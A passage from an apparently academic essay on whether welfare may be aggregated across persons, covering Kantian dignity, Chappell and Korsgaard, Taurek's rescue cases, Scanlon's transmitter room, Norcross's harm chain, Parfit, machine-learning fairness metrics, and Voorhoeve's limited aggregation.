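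The protection against torture has a similar weakness. It depends on how much the planner dreads the bad life compared with how much she looks forward to the good ones, so a less fearful planner would accept the trade. Either way, she decides by whether the good lives would compensate her, but the person under torture never gets those lives. *Aggregative principles of social justice* suggests that she might lose her memory between lives, in which case no later self would remember the pain and be able to say whether it was worth it.

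## Whether persons are replaceable in a sum of welfare

A planner who expects to live every life in turn has a reason to care about each of them. Some critics suspect that ordinary utilitarians care only about welfare, not about the people who have it. If so, utilitarians deny that people have individual moral worth, meaning importance in their own right and not only as contributors to a total.

Someone who thinks that Ann has individual moral worth thinks that a harm to Ann is bad for her sake, even if total welfare stays the same. This view doesn't settle how much Ann matters, whether she matters exactly as much as Bob, or whether a large enough benefit to Bob can justify the harm to her.

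Immanuel Kant used the phrase "moral worth" for a quality of actions rather than of persons. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, including a child he could easily cheat. If the shopkeeper is honest only because honesty is good for business, he does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth because he didn't do it from duty. This doesn't make the shopkeeper himself matter any less than anyone else.

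### Dignity and price

Kant calls the special standing of persons dignity and contrasts it with price. Something has a price if an equivalent can replace it, and dignity if it has no equivalent. McManus, in *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity*, quotes the passage in which Kant distinguishes two kinds of price. Skill at work has a market price because people need it, while wit has only a "fancy price" because people enjoy it. Morality has dignity, and so does humanity in so far as it is capable of morality.

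Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that we should think of dignity as a status, not a kind of value. If dignity were a very large amount of value, two people would have twice as much of it as one, and a utilitarian could include it in the sum. A status doesn't add up like that, just as two citizens with the vote are not twice as enfranchised as one.

*On the Dignity of Man in Kant* (von der Pfordten, 2009) argues that the *Groundwork* connects dignity with the kingdom of ends, an ideal community whose members make the moral laws they live under, rather than with Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, as readers often assume. So the claim that people have no equivalent and the claim that we must not merely use them need separate arguments.

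### People as receptacles

Critics who say that utilitarians ignore individual moral worth often borrow an image from Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian. In *Practical Ethics*, he writes that the version of utilitarianism that maximizes total welfare treats sentient beings like receptacles with valuable contents. Breaking one is no loss if everything inside can be poured into another. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in Kant's tradition, says more harshly that for utilitarians, people and animals are "just the place where the valuable things happen" (quoted by Erich in *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard*).

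The utilitarian philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, finds several complaints in this image. One is about motive. A utilitarian might relieve Bob's agony because she wants less agony in the world, and have no interest in Bob. Chappell agrees that this would be perverse, but a utilitarian can just as well hold that agony is bad because it is bad for Bob. The difference would show if she became convinced that some pain was good for him. If she cares about Bob, she would no longer have a reason to remove that pain for its own sake, but if she cares about the amount of pain, she still would.

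Another complaint is about deaths that are offset by new lives. Suppose someone with 40 units of welfare ahead of her dies, and a new person comes into existence who will have 41. The total is one unit higher, but few people would call this an improvement. Chappell suggests that utilitarians should count the thwarting of a person's plans and projects as a further harm. If that harm is 10 units, people are harder to replace but still replaceable, because the total rises whenever the newcomer will have more than 50.

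Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, imagines annihilating a world of struggling people and replacing them with a happier population. She says this would be better for nobody and worse for the many who would die sooner, so her answer, unlike Chappell's, doesn't depend on how happy the newcomers are.

### One dose of antivenom

Chappell's main example is Connie, who has two poison victims in front of her and only enough antivenom for one. Total welfare will be the same whichever she saves. Connie notices this and feels completely indifferent, as if she had to choose between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks she is making a deep moral mistake by treating the victims as fungible, meaning replaceable by an equivalent without loss.

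He thinks Connie goes wrong by wanting only the largest possible total and seeing each victim as a means to it. Her attitude does suit some choices. If a massage would be equally pleasant on the left foot or the right, it makes sense not to care which, because the pleasure is all one wants. But someone who can save either a great painting or an equally great sculpture will lose something valuable in itself whichever she saves, so it makes sense for her to feel torn.

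Chappell proposes that utilitarians think of people in this second way. Ann's welfare, Bob's welfare and everyone else's are then each good in themselves, with equal weight, so total welfare is not the only thing that is good in itself. A good agent has a separate desire for each person's welfare. With one dose and two victims, two equally strong desires conflict, and she feels ambivalent where Connie felt indifferent.

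Suppose the antivenom is worth 80 to whoever gets it. If we write Ann's gain first, saving Ann gives (80, 0) and saving Bob gives (0, 80). Connie looks only at the sums, which are both 80, so she sees no difference. Chappell's agent sees two different lists, and in each one a particular person goes without the 80 they could have had. Chappell's agent then adds the same numbers and also gets a tie.

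The difference in attitude remains when the gain is larger than the loss. If you have to invest $5 to earn $10, you have nothing to regret, since you only wanted the money. If a policy benefits Ann by 10 and harms Bob by 5, Chappell's agent supports it because the benefit outweighs the harm, but still regrets the harm for Bob's sake because, on Chappell's account, the benefit does not cancel it.

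Some people suspect that exact numbers are the real problem, because adding a dollar to one side would break the tie between Ann and Bob. Chappell allows that utilitarians could treat two lives as only roughly equal in value, so that a dollar wouldn't settle the choice. He doesn't think respect requires this, since a person can be genuinely torn even when the slightest inducement would decide the choice.

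A harder problem is that nobody can have a separate desire for the welfare of a stranger they have never heard of. Chappell's agent relies instead on a general desire for the welfare of such people, which stands in for the separate desires she would have if she knew about them. This is reasonable for one person in an emergency. But an official who sets a policy for ten million strangers has to rely on that general desire for nearly all of them, and her thinking may closely resemble Connie's.

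### Does equal value already set a price?

Korsgaard rejects adding up welfare across persons, as well as the attitude that persons are replaceable. She argues that everything good is good for someone. A carrot is good for a rabbit because of what rabbits need, but it is not good for a cat. Goodness is therefore a relation between a thing and a creature, not a property the thing has on its own. Combining red flowers makes a red bouquet, but combining what is good for one person with what is good for another may produce something that isn't good for anybody.

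In Korsgaard's example, Adam and Bella each have 6 units of happiness. Giving some of Adam's chocolate to Bella, who loves it more than he does, leaves him with 5 and her with 9, so the total rises from 12 to 14. Korsgaard says that this is better for Bella and worse for Adam, and that there is nothing more to say. There is no combined person, Adam-plus-Bella, for whom the new arrangement is better.

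Utilitarians can agree that the total of people's goods is not good for any one person. Chappell also thinks that happiness is good because it is good for someone, but he still adds up different people's happiness. Debts are relations too, since each is owed to someone, and they can be added. What a firm owes Adam plus what it owes Bella is not owed to any one person, but the firm still has good reason to know the sum. Korsgaard needs to show that a total of people's goods gives nobody a reason to act, and this doesn't follow just from goodness being a relation.

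Korsgaard's view also has a serious drawback. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, she accepts that it permits changes "in the name of the good" only if they leave nobody worse off. Taxing the rich to feed the poor fails that condition, so she would have to defend it as a matter of justice. She can still say that we should save a dying person before giving chocolate to thousands of others, because the dying person has a stronger claim on our help than any one of them. She can make that judgment by comparing people's goods without adding them together.

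Her argument from dignity challenges Chappell more directly. She claims that even regarding two lives as equal in value puts a price on them, because it means that one can "comfortably exchange one life for another". Chappell could answer that his agent isn't comfortable. But by Kant's definition, whatever has an equivalent has a price, and two lives of equal weight are equivalents however bad the chooser feels.

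Chappell shows that utilitarians needn't treat people as fungible, but not that they can give people dignity in Kant's sense. Utilitarians may not mind, because for Korsgaard, dignity in this sense means that we have no general duty to save the larger of two groups. Many people will find that harder to accept than the thought that two lives are worth the same.

### Amy and Jim

Chappell's later forum essay, *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* (2025), turns the accusation back on critics of aggregation by comparing two characters. Aggregating Amy has a separate desire for each person's flourishing. Generic Jim wants only that the worst-off position be as good as possible. He stops caring about someone's suffering as soon as he finds somebody worse off, and he doesn't care how many people are in the worst position.

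Chappell thinks that Amy is plainly the better person, and that her attitude leads to adding. Someone who would be content with either fudge or chocolate probably just wants something sweet. If she also wants a walk in the woods for its own sake, she would rather have both the walk and the sweet than only one. Similarly, someone who has a separate desire for each of five people to live will want all five to live more than she wants any one of them to.

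This argument works against Jim, but few critics of utilitarianism are like him. A critic who accepts Norcross's distinction between judging outcomes and deciding what one may do can be more upset by five deaths than by one and still refuse to kill one person to save the five.

Chappell says that we fail to value two people independently if the presence of one makes saving the other any less important. Hirose's rule for two people gives the worse-off person three times the weight of the better-off. If Ann is at 5 and Bob is at 10, a small gain to Ann counts at three quarters of its size. If Bob then falls to 2, the same gain to Ann counts at only one quarter. Hirose's rule therefore fails Chappell's standard, if we extend that standard from saving people to benefiting them in general. A prioritarian sum meets it, because the weight of a gain to Ann depends only on how badly off she is. Chappell's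 standard therefore favours some kind of sum, but gives no reason to prefer the plain utilitarian sum to a weighted one.

### When the chooser is a program

Chappell's defence changes how a chooser should feel but not what she should choose. Connie and Amy would both choose option A in the earlier 101-person example, although Amy would regret the 60 points that one person loses. Chappell accepts that critics may still think utilitarianism recommends the wrong actions.

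Regret may lead a person to look for a better option next time, or to apologise and make amends. A program that only outputs a score does none of this. If Connie and Amy each wrote such a program, both could contain the same utilitarian sum and output the same gain of 40 for option A. Nobody could tell from the code which programmer cared about the individual people.

A designer might try to build regret into the score by counting every loss double. Option A's gains add up to 100 and its doubled loss to 120, so it would score −20, and the program would rank it below leaving everyone alone. This protects the loser, but it replaces the utilitarian sum with another rule. If the designer instead adds a regret figure that never affects the ranking, the figure only annotates the result.

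A record of who loses would preserve the individual effects that the sum discards. The record is necessary because people can't regret or repair a loss they don't know about. It is not enough to ensure that they treat persons as irreplaceable, since a bank can record the serial number of every banknote and still regard the notes as interchangeable.

An explanation can do more for the person who lost than an expression of regret, because someone has to address it to her and she may be able to show that the program used a wrong figure. If the figures were right, the honest explanation is that other people gained more than she lost. She can fully understand this and still have the same complaint.

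Unlike a record or an explanation, compensation changes how the person who lost out fares, and she might well prefer it to any amount of regret. But it works only when something can make up for the loss, and nobody can compensate a victim who dies without antivenom. Even when payment is possible, assuming that it settles the matter means treating the loss as something with a price.

None of these can entirely replace regret, but the people who run the program can still feel regret if they know who lost and how much. A utilitarian who accepts Chappell's defence therefore has a reason to object to systems that report only a total. Such a system leaves its operators in Connie's position, whatever they would have felt if they had seen the list.

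### A Kantian test for machine learning

Mougan and Brand (2023), in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, apply Korsgaard's criticism to fairness metrics, which are statistical tests of whether a model treats people fairly. They call a metric utilitarian if it depends on the model's errors, such as how often a lender's model rejects people in each group who would have repaid. They call it deontological, meaning based on duties rather than results, if it depends only on the model's behavior, such as whether it approves each group at the same rate. By their count, 12 of the 14 group metrics in one survey depend on errors.

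Mougan and Brand's main case is a Black couple in North Carolina who had high credit scores and more than enough savings for the down payment. The couple could not get a mortgage because one of them was a contract worker. Mougan and Brand argue that treating applicants as ends in themselves means looking at the whole person rather than a single trait.

The case is persuasive, but the classification of equal error rates as a utilitarian rule is less so. A utilitarian wants the greatest total welfare, while requiring equal error rates across groups restricts how errors are distributed and may lower the total. Mougan and Brand also say that utilitarians permit adding welfare across people because they don't consider individuals intrinsically valuable, but Chappell's version of utilitarianism is a counterexample.

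The doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) repeats the Kantian critique and proposes a test called Equal Treatment. The test uses Shapley values, which divide a model's output for one person among the inputs according to how far each input raised or lowered the score. A model passes if these values are statistically independent of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. In symbols, this is S(f, X) ⊥ Z, where f is the model, X is people's data, S gives the Shapley values and Z is the protected characteristic.

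To check this, an auditor trains a second model to predict each person's group from the Shapley values alone. If it predicts better than chance, the original model is treating the groups differently. The auditor can then examine which inputs revealed the group.

Suppose a lender's model adds points for income and savings. Everyone in one group gets 2 for income and 8 for savings, and everyone in another group of the same size gets 8 and 2. All of them score 10, so the approval rates are equal. But the average for each input is 5, so the Shapley values for income and savings are −3 and +3 in the first group and +3 and −3 in the second. A second model can use these values to tell the groups apart every time, so the lender's model fails Equal Treatment. Mougan Navarro proves that a model that passes Equal Treatment also has equal outcomes across groups, but the reverse isn't always true.

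This makes Equal Treatment a stricter check for discrimination than comparing approval rates. It may not answer the Kantian critique, because it compares groups, and Mougan and Brand themselves object that judging people by group membership erodes the value of each individual. The thesis considers a metric that compares individuals directly but rejects it because it can miss discrimination against a group. A model that sacrificed one applicant in a thousand to benefit the rest could pass Equal Treatment if it did so in the same way in every group. Any two members of a group could also trade places without changing the result, so applicants are as interchangeable within their group as they are in a utilitarian sum.

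## Whether the number of people should count

Connie had one dose of antivenom for two victims, so one would die whatever she did. Suppose instead that one victim needs the whole dose and five others could each survive on a fifth of it. Most people think it obvious that the five should get it. The American philosopher John Taurek (1977) denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?*, which discusses a case with the same structure and calls the person who needs the whole dose David. All six would die without the drug, so any reason to save the five must lie in their number.

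### David and the five

Taurek's main argument is that nobody suffers the combined loss of five lives. If the five die, each loses his own life, and his loss is no greater because four others die too. David would lose just as much as any of them, so a rescuer who saves the five doesn't spare anyone a greater loss than David's.

Taurek admits that he would count objects if he were rescuing them from a fire. Five equally valuable objects are worth five times as much to him as one, so he would save the five. But he cares about a person's death because of what it means to that person, and he doesn't think such losses add up to a larger loss. He also rejects the reply that five deaths are simply a worse outcome. David can ask "Worse for whom?", and Taurek doesn't see what answer would give David a reason to prefer his own death.

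Taurek sees no reason to favour either side, so he would flip a coin, which gives each of the six a 50% chance. He would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other, but he doesn't say that everybody must flip a coin. In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) reads him as allowing a rescuer to save either group outright, though flipping a coin best expresses equal concern. On this reading, a rescuer still can't save just one of the five and pour the rest of the drug away, because that would let four people die for nobody's benefit.

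Taurek also considers a coastguard captain who can sail to the crowded north of a volcanic island or to the nearly empty south. He allows that the captain may have a duty to go north, because the islanders might have agreed to a policy of saving the larger group before they knew where they would be in an emergency. At that point, the policy gives each of them the best chance of rescue. But Taurek thinks this justification fails if the southerners already know that they live in the small settlement, since the policy then lowers their chances.

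Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that we already understand sums of suffering within one life. Fifty minor headaches can involve more suffering than one migraine, even though the person never feels all fifty at once. If fifty people have one such headache each, there is about as much suffering, though again nobody feels the total. Taurek can still say that the extra suffering doesn't make the outcome worse, but then he has to hold that a million people in pain is no worse than one person in the same pain. Parfit could think of almost nobody else who believed that.

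Taurek also argues from David's own position. If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without doing wrong, and Taurek infers that a third party may take David's side too. Parfit answers that David's permission to save himself does not extend to a bystander who loses nothing either way. If it did, we would have no duty to relieve one stranger's agony rather than another stranger's minor pain, provided the second stranger could permissibly have relieved his own pain first. Taurek accepts something close to this. He thinks it would not be wrong to save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Few people will agree, so Parfit has the stronger argument here.

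The proposal to flip a coin is harder to dismiss. Parfit agrees that there is something to be said for equal chances, but he thinks the loss of life outweighs it. With one person against five, flipping a coin saves three people on average, two fewer than going straight to the five. Parfit says that he saves the larger number because he gives equal weight to saving each person: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

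### Breaking the tie

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon wanted to reach Parfit's verdict without adding different people's losses together. Their argument begins with a case that has one person on each side.

1. A rescuer can save either Al or Bob. Their claims balance, so neither has priority.
2. Cait now joins Bob, and she too will die without help.
3. If the rescuer still treats the choice as a tie, he decides exactly as he would have done if Cait had not been there.
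4. Equal treatment requires each person's claim to make a difference when it can. The rescuer must therefore save Bob and Cait.

Bob's claim balances Al's, and no claim is left to balance Cait's. The same matching applies to five people against one, or to 1,001 against 1,000.

Critics charge that this is still a form of adding. Cait's claim alone only ties with Al's. It wins because Bob's claim has already offset Al's, so the verdict depends on what Bob and Cait have at stake together. Michael Otsuka, a philosopher then sympathetic to Taurek's side, pressed an objection of this kind in 2000. Kamm and Scanlon can reply that matching needs less information than adding, because the rescuer only has to know that the claims are equal, not how much worse two deaths are than one. The procedures do differ, but they recommend the same choice whenever the claims are equal, and anyone who thought that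 only individuals can have complaints will wonder why Bob's presence should help Cait.

Muñoz attacks the appeal to equality in step 4 by comparing rescues with voting. A voting rule treats people equally if swapping two voters' names never changes the result. Majority rule passes this test, and so does a unanimity rule, under which any voter can block an option. But one changed vote can break a tie under majority rule, while it may leave a deadlock in place under unanimity. Taurek's view resembles the unanimity rule. It may be a bad rule for rescues, and Muñoz himself calls the view "extreme, bordering on incredible", but it doesn't count David for more than anyone else.

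Kamm's second argument ranks outcomes. If we list the welfare of Al, Bob and Cait in that order, saving Bob and Cait gives (0, 100, 100), saving only Bob gives (0, 100, 0), and saving Al gives (100, 0, 0). Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob, since it is better for Cait and worse for nobody. Saving only Bob is exactly as good as saving Al, since the outcomes differ only in who is saved. It follows, without adding up different people's welfare, that saving Bob and Cait is better than saving Al.

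Taurek can deny that two lives are exactly equal in value, as Korsgaard did. Muñoz suggests he should say that they are "on a par", meaning that neither is worse than the other but they differ in ways that matter. Improving the outcome in which Bob lives then need not make it better than the one in which Al does. This blocks the argument. But when two things are on a par, a large enough difference usually settles the comparison with a third. One person's finger may be on a par with another's, yet saving somebody's life is clearly better than saving either. Taurek has to hold that Cait's whole life is not a large enough difference.

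Philosophers have continued trying to count people without aggregating. According to Muñoz, Henning (2023) proposes that an impartial rescuer should defer to the majority of those affected. Muñoz objects that this assumes one more vote must break a tie. Zhang (2024) develops another solution in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*. Muñoz says this solution relies on two deaths being worse than one. Muñoz conjectures that no argument from neutral premises will settle the matter.

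*Save the Five*, a reply to Taurek, tries to find such a premise: we should raise a person's odds of surviving whenever this makes no difference to anybody else. Suppose a die roll has put one of six people on a small island and the other five on a larger one, and the rescuer doesn't know the result. Each of the six has a ⅚ chance of survival if he sends his ship to the larger island and a ⅙ chance if he sends it to the smaller one. If he could choose separately for each person, he should pick the better odds every time. Those six choices together have the same effect as sending the ship to the larger island, where it saves five.

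This argument never combines two people's losses, and a Taurekian will find its premise hard to reject. It applies only while the rescuer doesn't know who is where. But *Save the Five* also asks what he would have to learn to no longer have a duty to save the five. A name or a photograph seems too trivial to make that difference. At most, Taurek's view holds only in cases where the rescuer knows all six people well and has no special concern for any of them, which must be rare.

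### Jones in the transmitter room

The harms so far have been equal. Scanlon's best-known example, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), involves a serious harm to one man and a trivial loss to a great many people. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes the original version. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can't free him without taking the station off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury won't get any worse if they wait.

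Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. His theory, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by principles that no one could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only for reasons that single individuals have. Jones can object to a principle that lets the rescuers wait, because it would leave him in agony for an hour, while a viewer can object to one that requires them to act now, because she would miss a quarter of an hour of football. Since no viewer can add the others' disappointment to her own, the rescuers compare Jones's objection with each viewer's separately, and his is stronger every time.

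Suppose that Jones loses 50 units of welfare from the hour of pain and that each viewer would lose 0.01 from the interruption. With 5,000 viewers, the two totals are equal. With a million, the viewers' total is 10,000, or 200 times Jones's loss, and a utilitarian would leave him there. Pairwise comparison compares Jones's loss of 50 with a single viewer's loss of 0.01, however many people are watching.

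This differs from maximin. In the example with 101 people, maximin preferred option C, which gave everyone 0.3, to option D, which gave 100 people 50 each and the last person nothing. A pairwise comparison based only on what each person stands to lose favors D by a wide margin, because the last person can complain of losing 0.3 under D, but each of the others can complain of losing 49.7 under C.

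Scanlon lets the number of people decide between equal burdens, and he suggests that numbers may also count when one burden is not much smaller than the other. Missing part of a football match is a much smaller burden than an hour of electric shocks, so neither exception applies to the viewers.

Bertram doubts that the example appeals to a widely shared conviction. A commenter on his post raised a more awkward problem, which is that Jones needs rescuing from a harm, while the viewers would only miss a benefit. Someone who thinks preventing harm matters more than providing benefits could side with Jones without objecting to aggregation itself. A cleaner test would involve pain on both sides.

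Van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz's judgment that Scanlon's contractualism succeeds only if its treatment of aggregation does. Zhang quotes Scanlon as saying that when he finished the book he was "under no illusion" that he had solved the problem. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, has since written that it may have been a mistake to develop a specific moral theory from the idea that we should be able to justify our actions to others.

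### From deaths to headaches

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing harms*, does put pain on both sides. A vast number of people have fairly minor headaches, which will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. For a consequentialist, whether the killing is permissible depends on which outcome is worse. Norcross argues that enough headaches would be worse than the death. His argument has three premises:

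1. Harms form a series that runs from death down to a mild headache, in which each harm is only slightly less bad than the one before.
2. However many people suffer one of these harms, it would be worse if some larger number suffered the next one down.
3. Whenever one outcome is worse than a second, which is itself worse than a third, the first outcome is also worse than the third.

We might judge one death less bad than ten people becoming completely paralysed, and that less bad than a hundred people losing the use of both legs. After enough steps like these we reach headaches, and the third premise, which philosophers call transitivity, lets us conclude that enough headaches are worse than the death. How many it takes depends on the number of steps and how fast the number of people grows. If there are twenty steps and each needs twice as many people as the last, about a million headaches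 outweigh a death. If each needs ten times as many, it takes 10²⁰, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

A critic who holds that no number of headaches is worse than a death has to give up one of the premises. The first is hard to deny, because for almost any two harms we can describe one in between that is a little milder or shorter. Some philosophers deny transitivity, but then A can be worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, and every option may be worse than some other.

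Most critics will have to deny the second premise by saying that somewhere along the chain there is a harm so serious that no number of people suffering the next one down could be worse. Dorsey (2009) takes this kind of approach in *Headaches, Lives and Value*. He accepts that the argument is valid but holds that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life, because some components of well-being are superior to others in any quantity. Pairwise comparison breaks the chain at the first step if we use it to rank outcomes. Either way, two harms that are almost equally bad for the people who suffer them must differ enormously in moral importance. It is uncomfortable to say that one death is worse than a million cases of something nearly as bad as death.

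A critic who isn't a consequentialist can also grant that the headaches are worse and still refuse to kill anyone to stop them. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit mentions a similar position about rescue cases, that the urgency of people's claims doesn't always match the badness of outcomes. On that view, we might have to help Jones even though more suffering would result. Norcross's chain doesn't count against this position, because all its premises are about which outcomes are worse.

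Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives a shorter argument based on everyday risks. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since the risk would kill five of them on average. It is also better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have moderate headaches for twenty-four hours. So one death is better than five million headaches. The second claim is plausible if we ask what each person would accept for her own sake, since people accept a small risk of a fatal accident when they drive to a chemist for aspirin. A critic can agree with that but deny that it shows how to rank outcomes in which one person dies and others are spared the headaches.

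### A minute for everyone

Parfit's best-known argument for full aggregation, in his 2003 article *Justifiability to Each Person*, relies mainly on arithmetic. Parfit argues against the principle that we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute each.

A year has 525,600 minutes. Imagine a community of 1,051,201 people. Once for each person, we choose whether to give that person a year or give everyone else a minute.

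| | Total life gained from one choice | Gain per person after all the choices |
|---|---|---|
| A year for one person | 1 year | 1 year |
| A minute for everyone else | 1,051,200 minutes, or 2 years | 2 years |

If we follow the principle every time, each person gets one extra year. If we hand out the minutes every time, each person gets a minute on 1,051,200 occasions, or two years in total, so following the principle leaves everyone a year worse off.

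Scanlon has a good answer to the repeated case, because he accepts adding up benefits within one life. If we judge the whole series of choices together, each person compares one year with two years' worth of minutes, and everyone prefers the minutes. Pairwise comparison then favors the minutes without combining benefits to different people. He could still say that we should give the year to one person when the choice arises only once, because nobody will receive the other minutes that would make up for missing the year.

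But this makes the right choice today depend on how many similar choices are coming. Parfit thought that only a rule of thumb could depend on circumstances in this way, and that a fundamental moral principle could not. Defenders of aggregation add that a minute of life is worth as much on the first occasion as on the millionth. If the minutes are better across the whole series and every choice is worth the same, they must be better in each one. (This assumes that the minutes come at ordinary times. An extra minute on a deathbed may be worth very little until there are enough of them to do something with.)

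The addition is sound, but it measures how much good each choice does. A contractualist can agree that a million minutes contain more good than a year and still ask which individual has the strongest complaint. In a one-off choice, the person who loses the year has the strongest complaint. Parfit's argument doesn't refute that answer, but it shows that people who apply it case by case can all end up worse off.

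### Helping Jones because he is worse off

Parfit agreed with Scanlon that we should rescue Jones, but thought Scanlon's explanation was wrong. Jones would be much worse off than the viewers, so a prioritarian would give extra weight to helping him. In his 2016 talk *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit argued that utilitarians are right to think that numbers count, but wrong to think that it makes no difference how benefits and burdens are distributed.

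Two medical cases distinguish between these explanations. Jack and several other people are all 25, and the table shows the age each would live to.

| | No treatment | Treat Jack | Treat the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case One | Jack 30, others 70 | everyone 70 | Jack 30, others 75 |
| Case Two | everyone 30 | Jack 70, others 30 | everyone 35, including Jack |

In Case One, Jack would gain 40 years and each of the others would gain 5. Pairwise comparison favours Jack. Priority for the worse off does too, at least until there are a great many others. In Case Two, everyone starts equally well off. Pairwise comparison still favours giving Jack his 40 years, even if a million others would each go without 5. Parfit calls this conclusion "clearly false". With only seven others, treating everyone adds 8 × 5 = 40 years, the same as treating Jack alone, and shares them equally. Parfit thinks that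 six others, or perhaps even fewer, might be enough to justify treating everyone.

Defenders of Parfit's explanation offer a similar example, in which we can give either five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer or fifty more years to one adult. The adult would gain ten times as much as any one child, so a simple pairwise rule favours him, but the children would together gain five million years. Scanlon could reply that the children's claims are stronger than the number of years suggests, since he accepts that being worse off can strengthen a claim. He can't say this about Case Two, because Jack and the others are equally badly off, so Case Two is more damaging to his view. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, makes the same point with twenty years for one person and five years for each of a thousand others.

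Parfit had already suggested in *Innumerate Ethics* that what looks like opposition to adding may be concern for the worst off. We may feel sure that we should save one person from blindness rather than any number of people from arthritis. If the one person already has arthritis and all the others are already blind, many people will feel less sure, even though the harms we could prevent are the same. If they were objecting to adding, this change shouldn't affect their judgment.

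Giving priority to the worse off does not ensure that Jones's loss outweighs the viewers' losses. As in the example with 101 people, finite weights only raise the number needed to outweigh one person. Suppose that a unit of welfare counts ten times as much for Jones as for a viewer. His loss of 50 then counts as 500, which 50,000 viewers who each lose 0.01 will match, and a World Cup match has a much larger audience.

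It is also unclear whether Jones is worse off than the viewers. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit discusses many people who spent yesterday in agony and face minor pain today, and one person who had minor pain yesterday and faces agony today. He argues that past suffering counts, and that we should judge who is worst off by their whole lives. By that standard, an hour of shocks may matter very little. If Jones has had a happy life, he is still better off than many of the lonely or seriously ill people watching the match, and they would get priority. A prioritarian can protect him by considering only how people fare during that hour, but must then give up Parfit's claim about whole lives.

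### Numbers too large to picture

Defenders of full aggregation can instead accept that enough viewers would outweigh Jones and try to explain why this sounds so wrong. They say that people don't really grasp large numbers. A million, a billion and a googolplex of viewers all feel like "a lot", although a billion is a thousand times a million and a googolplex is far larger than either. If our intuition about the case barely changes as the audience grows, perhaps we shouldn't trust it.

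Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, and Stephan Dickert and colleagues reviewed the research on it in 2015, focusing on how people value human lives. In the most famous study, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

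This is evidence that people's valuations can fail to keep up with numbers. But it concerns willingness to pay for a good cause, and each group saw only one of the three figures. It doesn't directly test whether people who compare one man's agony with a crowd's disappointment are making the same mistake. Someone who believes that no viewer's complaint can match Jones's will deliberately give the same answer for every audience size.

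The explanation still weakens the Transmitter Room as evidence against adding. With the figures used above, a utilitarian and a contractualist would both rescue Jones if there were fewer than 5,000 viewers. They disagree only about larger audiences, where intuitions are least reliable. Jack's second case involves only seven other people, so Parfit's objection to pairwise comparison doesn't have this weakness. But our poor grasp of large numbers doesn't give us a reason to leave Jones where he is. A defender of full aggregation needs a separate argument for that, such as Norcross's chain, which works only for someone who accepts every link.

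## Limited aggregation and which harms may be added up

Many people accept the early links of Norcross's chain but not its conclusion. They would save a thousand people from paraplegia rather than one person from death, but they would not let someone die to spare others a mild migraine, however many others there were. Pairwise comparison conflicts with the judgment about paraplegia, and full aggregation with the one about migraines.

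Philosophers who want to keep both judgments defend limited aggregation, also called partial aggregation. On this view, we may add up people's weaker moral claims to be helped against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough to count against the strongest claim competing with it. Scanlon suggested something similar when he let the number of people count in choosing between burdens of nearly equal size.

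Steuwer's *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* explains why two ways a programmer might score harms fail to give both judgments. The first gives death infinite disvalue. No number of migraines can then outweigh a death, but no number of paraplegias can either, and two deaths count as no worse than one. The second caps the total for each kind of harm, so that even a billion migraines count for less than a life. Each additional person then adds less than the one before, and once enough people face a severe disability, sparing one more of them adds less to the score than curing a headache. Steuwer concludes that we need a rule about which claims count at all.

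### Voorhoeve's procedure

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls his rule Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five steps:

1. Give a claim to everyone whose welfare is at stake.
2. Treat claims as competing if we can't satisfy them together.
3. Measure each claim's strength. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
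4. Keep only the relevant claims, which are the ones strong enough compared with their strongest competitor.
5. Add up the strengths of the relevant claims on each side and choose the side with the larger sum.

To run the procedure, we have to invent some numbers. Suppose a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, a claim to avoid paraplegia 60, and a claim to avoid a mild migraine 0.1. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim.

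When one person faces death and a thousand face paraplegia, the cut-off is 10, so the paraplegia claims, at 60 each, are relevant. They add up to 60,000 against 100 for the death, so we should save the thousand. Even two paraplegia claims would outweigh the death, since they add up to 120.

When one person faces death and any number face migraines, the cut-off is still 10. Step 4 removes every migraine, so the dying person wins by 100 to 0. Under full aggregation, 1,001 migraines would outweigh the death. Migraines do count when less is at stake on the other side, so six of them outweigh one bruised ankle with a strength of 0.5.

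Whether a harm is relevant depends on which harm it competes with, so choices can form a cycle. Suppose ten severe impairments outweigh a death and a hundred mild impairments outweigh ten severe ones, but mild impairments are irrelevant when weighed against a death. We should then save the ten people rather than the one, the hundred rather than the ten, and the one rather than the hundred. Norcross's chain ruled out such cycles only in rankings of outcomes, not in choices about whom to save.

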